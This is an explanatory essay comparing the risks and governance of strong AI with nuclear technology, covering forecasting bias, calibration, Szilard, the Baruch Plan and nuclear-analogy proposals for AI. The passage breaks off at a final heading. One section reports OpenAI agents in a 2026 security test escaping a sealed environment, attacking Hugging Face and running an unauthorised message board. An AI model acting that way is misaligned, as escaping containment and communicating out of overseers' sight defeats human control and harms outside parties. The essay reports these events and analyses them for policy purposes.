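# Comparing the risks of strong AI with nuclear technology, and how extreme fears and hopes bias forecasts

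## Strong AI, nuclear technology and biased forecasts: the terms and history needed

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. At the extremes, people predict that a malevolent superintelligence will destroy humanity or that machines will end scarcity and disease. People on all sides of the argument use nuclear technology as a precedent to convey how dangerous AI is, explain the race to build it or propose ways of controlling it. A nuclear comparison is any argument that draws a conclusion about AI from the history, physics or control of nuclear weapons or nuclear power.

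Claims that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or that it will end disease, may reflect fear or hope as well as evidence. Both predictions are older than the systems people now apply them to. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) found that people used the word "singularity" for both. In one usage, AI becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence unless people take precautions. In the other, people merge with their technology, and their descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden complained that the press kept confusing the two.

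To show that fear or hope biases forecasts, researchers need to compare forecasts with outcomes, or run experiments that change people's feelings while keeping the facts the same. Dreading an event is not evidence that someone overestimates its probability, because a frightened or hopeful person can still be right.

### Strong AI and superintelligence

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in a different sense, to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, which he denied. The risks and benefits discussed here do not depend on that question, since a machine with no inner life could still design a weapon or a vaccine. AI companies more often speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and mean roughly what "strong AI" means here, though their definitions vary. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026),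 OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September as the beginning of the "AGI era". That is the company's description of its own product, and it is weak evidence that the model meets any particular definition of AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its current sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither strong AI nor superintelligence, because it can do only one thing. The difference between the two terms matters for forecasting because a person can expect strong AI within a few years and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

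By late 2026 AI systems could do long stretches of technical work alone, provided that a computer could check the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives models tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long the people took. It published an update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Models do less well at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time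 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newsletters by thezvi describe similar unevenness. *AI #196* credits Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* says that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted.

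People disagree about how far the benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks are measured in hours, whereas the METR chart gives a figure of a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks and so overstate what the machines can do. Other evidence points to faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible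 range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to take METR's word for much of this. A forecaster who starts from the METR chart will reach a very different forecast from one who starts from OpenAI's task data, even if neither is influenced by fear or hope.

### Fission, bombs and reactors

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. One fission releases around 200 million electronvolts, whereas burning one carbon atom releases about four electronvolts. The new neutrons can split further nuclei, causing a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is 1, and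 grows if k is above 1.

A bomb designer wants k well above 1 for as long as the material stays together, about a millionth of a second. That is enough time for eighty generations of fissions, because each generation takes roughly ten billionths of a second. If each fission causes two more, the eightieth generation contains about 10²⁴ fissions, close to the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. The material has to be rich in nuclei that split easily. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, so weapon makers typically enrich it to around 90%, or use plutonium instead.

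Reactor operators hold k at 1, using control rods to absorb spare neutrons. A little under 1% of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds, and engineers design the reactor so that the chain reaction cannot continue without them. Power therefore changes slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, but it can overheat, burst and spread radioactive material, as one at Chernobyl did in 1986.

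Bombs and reactors share a supply chain. A plant that enriches uranium to 4% for reactors can, with more work, enrich it to 90% for bombs, and a uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Much nuclear diplomacy has been an attempt to permit reactors but not bombs.

In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Less than seven years later, on 6 August 1945, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Estimates of the deaths there by the end of that year range from about 70,000 to 140,000. On 9 August, a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki.

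In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the first serious plan for international control, an American proposal known as the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and it would not surrender its veto. The plan stalled at the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

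In 1957 governments founded a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that states did not divert material to weapons. It inspects and reports but owns no power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, recognised five nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promised never to acquire the bomb in return for access to civilian technology and a pledge from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. People who call for a nuclear-style regime for AI have these institutions in mind. They rely on inspection, which is a much weaker form of control than the ownership that Baruch proposed.

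### Bias, random error and decisions

A bias is an error that leans the same way across many judgements. Random error scatters in both directions. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a bias; one that reads two kilos over in the morning and two under at night is merely unreliable. The two kinds of error add up exactly:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

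The first term on the right is the bias, squared. Averaging many people's estimates reduces the scatter but not the bias. A survey of a thousand AI researchers can therefore cancel out their individual quirks, but if most of them share a hope that skews their estimates, the average will be off by about as much as they are. We can't detect this bias from disagreement alone. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the difference between their estimates.

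Decisions are also easy to mistake for forecasts. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, while a decision also depends on what is at stake. Homeowners who insure against fire do not expect a fire. Similarly, someone can think an AI disaster improbable, at 2% say, and still favour strict controls because the loss would be immense. Supporting the controls therefore does not imply an exaggerated fear. Opponents are not necessarily complacent either, since they may rate the danger just as high but think the controls useless.

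### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is desirable, but it is surprisingly easy to achieve. Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The first says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. The second says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated in the long run, but only the first helps people choose a dry day for an outing. Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a mathematical result in 1998 showing that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does.

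The Brier score separates the two. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. Take a single forecast of 30%:

The event does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
The event happens: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

In the picnic example, the first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% would do worse on average by saying 10% to sound calm or 60% to sound an alarm.

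A Brier score splits into two parts, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines for a family of scoring rules. The calibration part measures how far each stated probability lies from the frequency of the events that received it. The refinement part measures how much outcomes vary among events given the same probability. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on ten occasions and the event happens on six of them. The calibration part is (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09, the refinement part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the Brier score is their sum, 0.33. A bias towards pessimism or optimism appears in the calibration part. If fear inflates people's forecasts of disasters, the disasters they rate at 30% will happen less than 30% of the time.

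The "again and again" is essential, because one outcome cannot prove a probability wrong unless the probability was 0 or 1. If an event happens, that favours someone who said 60% over someone who said 30% by only two to one, which is weak evidence. But if a forecaster gives a 30% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events, about thirty should happen, give or take five or so. If sixty happen, that is strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

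Even with many forecasts, this method works less well for rare events. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it does not happen. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, a difference too small to notice in an average over many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% ones, so a ranking by average Brier score mostly rewards skill in the middle of the range. The paper recommends also reporting a logarithmic score, which penalizes the 0.01% forecaster much more than the 1% forecaster if the disaster happens. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) contrasts forecasting scores with a person's real gains and losses, which stop permanently at ruin.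 The Brier score does not account for ruin, since the largest penalty for a wrong forecast is one point, however much harm the event does.

Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored fairly. If extinction happens, nobody is left to record it. If humanity outlives the forecast's date, a forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, one who said 10% gets 0.01 and one who said 90% gets 0.81. Survivors will therefore always find that the most dismissive forecaster did best, even if the risk had been 10%. A forecast with no date can never be scored while humanity survives. Others can check these forecasters' records on nearer-term questions, but skill at predicting next year's benchmark results may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

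## Who compares AI with nuclear technology, and for what purpose

People who argue about AI have no record of past extinctions to go by, so they look for a precedent, and very often they choose the atomic bomb. The comparison is ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. People use it to make at least five arguments, some with opposite conclusions. Some people want governments to restrain AI because it is as dangerous as a bomb, while others want their own country to build it first for much the same reason.

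### Danger and the race

Elon Musk made the best-known comparison of danger. On 3 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (International Business Times, *Elon Musk*). He had dropped "potentially" by March 2018, when he spoke at the South by Southwest festival (Lepitak, 2018, *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*). He argued that nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads, so it was insane to have no regulatory oversight of something worse (SecurityBrief Asia, *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'*). He uses nuclear weapons only to convey the size of the harm, and the comparison doesn't show how likely an AI disaster is or how it would happen.

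In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a more careful version in a single sentence. The statement, reproduced in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement compares priorities, so someone could sign it while thinking nuclear war much more likely than an AI catastrophe. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk "on scale with nuclear war". The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the risk of extinction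 seriously, but they don't show that all the signers thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

American officials have used the same history to argue that the power that alarms Musk is the reason to develop AI quickly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to advanced AI, after the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks. These officials argue that the government reached its goal before its enemies in the 1940s by concentrating its money and scientists on it, and that the United States should do so again.

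### Models for control

In the same month as the extinction statement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described an international authority over every AI project above some threshold of capability or computing power. Tracking computing power and electricity use would help the authority find these projects. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The power to restrict deployment would make the authority stronger than the IAEA, which cannot stop a country from running a reactor. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not want to halt development altogether, because they expected enormous benefits and thought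 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists its three commitments for member states: to regulate their own most advanced AI, to share the benefits widely, and to jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. The main input is advanced chips, whose role is similar to that of enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear controls. The proposal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is open to the same complaint, that a group of advanced countries would be locking in its advantage over everyone else.

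Proposals for domestic AI regulation also borrow from nuclear power. Some researchers want AI companies to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators have to. Others want one external body to oversee the companies, or want the companies to have to report accidents and near misses. Another possible model is nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for any accident up to a limit and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

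Other people think regulating nuclear power was itself the disaster. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for preventing the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. He called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. His argument depends on how much of nuclear power's trouble regulators caused, and on whether AI's benefits would be as large as he expects.

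### Hatz's review of the research

Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, examined how researchers use the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as autonomous weapons. This left 43 works. Her criteria favour people who found the comparison worth pursuing, so we can't use the sample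 to estimate how many experts would reject it.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- how societies first tried to govern a transformative technology, mostly in the 1940s
- security and strategy among rival states
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country.

Interest in domestic regulation is fairly new, and Hatz describes the literature on it as quite optimistic. Earlier works tended to cover the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control the bomb, while recent ones more often cover the later decades of reactors, inspectors and treaties. She suggests AI is changing so fast that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers finish studying it.

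Her central finding is that researchers use the comparison in three ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. One is to borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the overall danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Another group adapted mutual assured destruction into a proposal for deterring attempts to dominate through superintelligence.

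Researchers also look for cautionary lessons. Toby Ord (2022) studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak, and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for that work. Finally, the history widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Serious statesmen once considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, so a researcher who proposes an international monopoly over computing power has a precedent.

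Hatz makes a good case that we can learn from a comparison even where it fails. But if both the similarities and the differences are useful, "the nuclear analogy" is very hard to refute as a whole, so each argument based on it needs to be checked separately. The precedent for bold policies is also weaker than it may sound, because governments once discussing a plan doesn't show that it could have worked.

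### The responsibility of scientists

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He thought the experience of the physicists who built the atomic bomb showed that scientists need to take personal responsibility, and that a project can move too fast and acquire a momentum of its own. He later suggested that scientists refuse to work on technologies that could cause harm. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, drew a milder lesson in 2023, saying that AI researchers should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed.

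Journalists often liken the heads of AI companies to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory and later argued for international control of atomic energy. An essay in War on the Rocks compares them with the American president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. An AI executive can also make a decision alone that might harm millions of people. But voters choose the president and Congress can remove him, while the executives answer to investors. The essay concludes that governments should regulate every company involved rather than rely on goodwill.

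### Leo Szilard's attempts at secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard saw the nuclear danger early and tried to prevent it, which is roughly what Joy later asked of scientists. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, treats his case as a close match for early action against AI risk. Katja Grace studied him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. People had been citing Szilard as proof that someone could foresee a disruptive technology and reduce its risks, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) says the institute wanted to check whether the story was true. The report also says that nobody had independently vetted Grace's conclusions.

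In 1933 Szilard began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and warned the British government that it might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. By 1936 he had persuaded the War Office to keep the patent secret. Grace could not tell whether he wanted to hide the idea or to alert the military, and she thinks the patent did neither. Leading British physicists considered his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he was considering, because nobody had yet discovered fission.

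When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep the work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history that draws on the physicists' letters, cables and interviews. Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They also disagreed about how likely the possibility was.

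By March, groups in New York and Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, so that number was now the sensitive fact. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled the Paris group, led by Frédéric Joliot, to propose that physicists submit their papers to journals as usual, to get credit, but that the journals delay printing them. Prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate.

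Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his group feared losing credit for the discovery and money for further work. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees, and they expected industrial power much sooner than bombs. An American news release had also misled them into thinking that the Washington laboratory had published their discovery first. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). After reading it, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The US Energy Department's history, in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, also attributes the collapse of self-censorship largely to Joliot's refusal.

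The campaign continued in 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to submit fission papers to his committee, which withheld the sensitive ones without government involvement. Fermi had already agreed, after losing his temper with Szilard, not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This makes carbon a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists measured its absorption wrongly, gave up on it, and depended instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

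In the most famous episode, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt set up a committee. Grace finds little sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard was a remarkably good forecaster, but his record of averting the danger is much weaker, and the case for citing him as a model for AI depends on that record.

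### The Baruch Plan as a precedent

Szilard tried to stop knowledge from spreading. After Hiroshima, governments discussed the far more ambitious idea of putting nuclear technology under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines these efforts from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority in what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that none would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The scheme depended on Soviet cooperation, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history.

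Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June. He told the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His changes made agreement harder. He wanted to abolish the veto on punishment and to survey Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of these steps as a hidden American veto. The Soviets would reveal secret information at the start, while the United States could still walk away having given up very little.

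The Soviet counterproposal was just as lopsided. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would decide under its own laws how to punish violations. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by then both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

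A bad forecast contributed to the failure. In September 1944 the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. President Truman believed Groves, and Baruch's team was content to leave without a deal because it expected decades of American dominance. The Soviet test came in August 1949, much closer to Bush and Conant's estimate than to Groves's.

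Groves may have believed what he wanted to believe, but he also had reasons for his forecast. The war had devastated the Soviet economy, and he was trying to buy up the world's uranium. Because that effort was a state secret, his critics could not check an assumption that his forecast partly depended on. A simple calculation, which Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman, would have been a useful corrective. Soviet output in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project.

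Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons, including that a shocking new technology can turn a seemingly naive proposal into official policy, that hard-headed officials may support such a proposal only while it suits them, and that secrecy damages both trust and decisions. They acknowledge that this is a single case, and they think the plan faced too many obstacles for any one of them to explain its failure. They therefore advise readers to focus more on how officials formed and changed their views than on the outcome.

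Campaigners and policy researchers often look for a single lesson in the failure of the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviets rejected the plan. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames governments' reluctance to surrender sovereignty and wants future agreements to make surrendering it easier. The post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* applies the episode to superintelligence, but its writer admits being unsure which lessons matter most. That uncertainty seems right, because historians can explain the failure in several ways.

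### The comparisons of autumn 2026

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology became more common between September and November 2026, after AI systems had done some of the things that earlier writers had only imagined. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. They had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up without permission. A War on the Rocks essay compares this with "surety", the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies lock their warheads away, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. The essay recommends stricter test environments and, possibly, delays in releasing more capable models.

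In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth attributes the alarm partly to AI agents' growing role in building their successors. Anthropic's chief executive had called on companies to slow down together, but neither Washington nor Beijing saw a reason to. Kluth first considers Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where neither would start a fire on purpose but either might by accident. He thinks even this image fails once the matches can strike themselves, because the Cold War theories assumed human players who wanted to survive, and an AI system might become a player without sharing that wish.

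The money in AI has also prompted comparisons with nuclear technology. Soon after Anthropic's stock-market listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, an opinion piece in Common Dreams accused AI's leaders of starting a new arms race and quoted Bill Gates's remark that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". The piece treats the Manhattan Project as a cautionary tale about scientists who had more influence over events than they later liked to admit, whereas the congressional commission had presented it in 2024 as something to repeat.

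## Where the two technologies are alike and where they differ

Several specialists in nuclear policy criticized the comparisons of autumn 2026, mainly arguing that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for one to serve as a model for the other. But each difference weakens only the arguments that assume the two are alike in that respect. For example, software is far easier to copy than enriched uranium, which is a serious problem for proposals to create an AI equivalent of the IAEA but no reason to think that an AI disaster would kill fewer people.

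The similarities are real but rather general. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and matter a great deal to rival powers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities and ten differences, and judge the differences more significant. Some of the similarities they list are questionable. They say that both technologies led to arms races, but the researchers whose work Hatz reviewed tend to avoid that term for AI competition as a whole, because most AI is not a weapon. They also say that both pose catastrophic risks. Existing nuclear stockpiles already pose such a risk, whereas the risk from AI is a forecast, and people often use the comparison with nuclear weapons to support that forecast.

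| Property | Nuclear technology | AI | Conclusion that the difference weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, with no substitute | Advanced chips, though better software reduces the number needed | That control of supply can last for decades |
| Detectability | Large plants and measurable, radioactive material | Visible data centres, but hidden activity inside them | That IAEA-style inspection would work |
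| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A copied model works as well as the original | That governments can stop the spread after the first success |
| Builders | Mainly states | Mainly companies | That a Manhattan Project or a treaty between governments is the natural model |
| Range of uses | Weapons, electricity, some medicine and research | Almost every industry | That states can trade civilian access for military restraint |
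| Speed of change | Fast at first, then slow | Fast | That a permanent agency could keep up |
| Shared demonstration of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing on that scale | That governments will soon agree on the danger |
| Ability to act | None | Agents choose their own methods | That guarding the technology and deterring its owners is enough |

### Materials, copies and inspections

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can learn a lot by keeping account of the material. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that chips are not a true counterpart to uranium. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling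 of Nvidia's chips into China, expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and point out that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. They see the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere.

This is a strong argument against permanent controls on AI but a weaker one against temporary controls. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. The value of a few extra years would depend on how governments used them.

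A more fundamental difference is that an AI model can be copied. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and make the plutonium, and they did not test a bomb until 1949. An AI model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, so someone who copies the weights has the model itself, not just instructions for making it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024), who favour controls on chips, accept that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls. Users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little further. Sherman (2026) adds in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data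 have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

A thief would still need hardware to run the model. One good computer may be enough for a small model, but the largest ones need racks of the chips that governments are trying to control. Because models can be copied, almost any attempt to contain small or published ones will fail, but a government that controls chips keeps some control over the largest ones.

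Data centres for advanced AI are hard to hide, because they are huge and use as much electricity as a city. Finding them is much easier than learning what their owners use them for, because a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with a similar difficulty that faced the negotiators of a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer the two countries settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without visiting the other, but left underground testing legal.

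Mauricio Baker (2023) offers the main reply to pessimism about inspection. As Hatz summarises Baker's study of nuclear verification, governments might reduce the verification problem for AI to a level they have managed before, provided they concentrate on chips and develop the methods and institutions early. Yonadav Shavit proposed one such method in the same year. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against that record. They would also need a register of every advanced chip, because otherwise a developer could train in a data centre they didn't know about.

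Baker and Shavit give good reasons to think that verifying an AI treaty may be possible, but their approach can work only for a limited time. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips, and it could eventually fit into a building that no inspector would think to visit.

### Companies, civilian uses and the pace of change

Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to figures that Klyman and Piliero cite. Companies also worked on the atomic bomb, and DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's main plutonium plant, but the government owned the results and decided how to use them. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticizes officials who treat that project as a model for AI. She recalls that Einstein's biggest regret was signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt that raised the possibility of a German bomb.

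The role of companies in AI also makes a treaty that binds only governments less useful. But it makes nuclear power a better precedent, because private firms run reactors under licence in several countries and regulators have supervised them for decades. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same is true of nuclear weapons.

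Klyman and Piliero see a sharp line between civilian and military uses in nuclear technology and no line in AI, but they overstate how sharp the nuclear line is. Enrichment plants can serve both purposes, and France reprocesses spent fuel for its civilian reactors. Still, nuclear inspectors can use instruments to distinguish reactor fuel from bomb-grade uranium, whereas no instrument can separate an AI model that helps chemists design drugs from one that helps a terrorist design a nerve agent, because the same model may do both.

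A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's depends on telling military and civilian uses apart. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI for related reasons, and one of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Hickey (2024), whose work Hatz also reviews, wants to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. Engineers would have to build in those differences before inspectors could check for them.

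Countries would also give up more by limiting AI, because it has so many uses. Most countries lose little by promising not to enrich uranium to 90%, but a comparable limit on AI might affect their hospitals, banks and factories, so they would have much more reason to refuse or cheat.

Nuclear weapons also advanced quickly at first, so the two technologies differ less in speed than they seem to. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that had destroyed Hiroshima less than nine years earlier. Nuclear designs then stabilized, but nobody knows whether AI designs will. Governments took over a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority, according to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial*. If they took as long to build an AI agency, its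 first rules might cover systems that nobody used any more.

Fast change is less of a problem for agreements about behaviour. Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It restricts how close their ships may come to each other and requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, whatever weapons the ships carry. An AI version might require governments to notify one another of dangerous incidents or of the start of large training runs.

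### Hiroshima and machines that act

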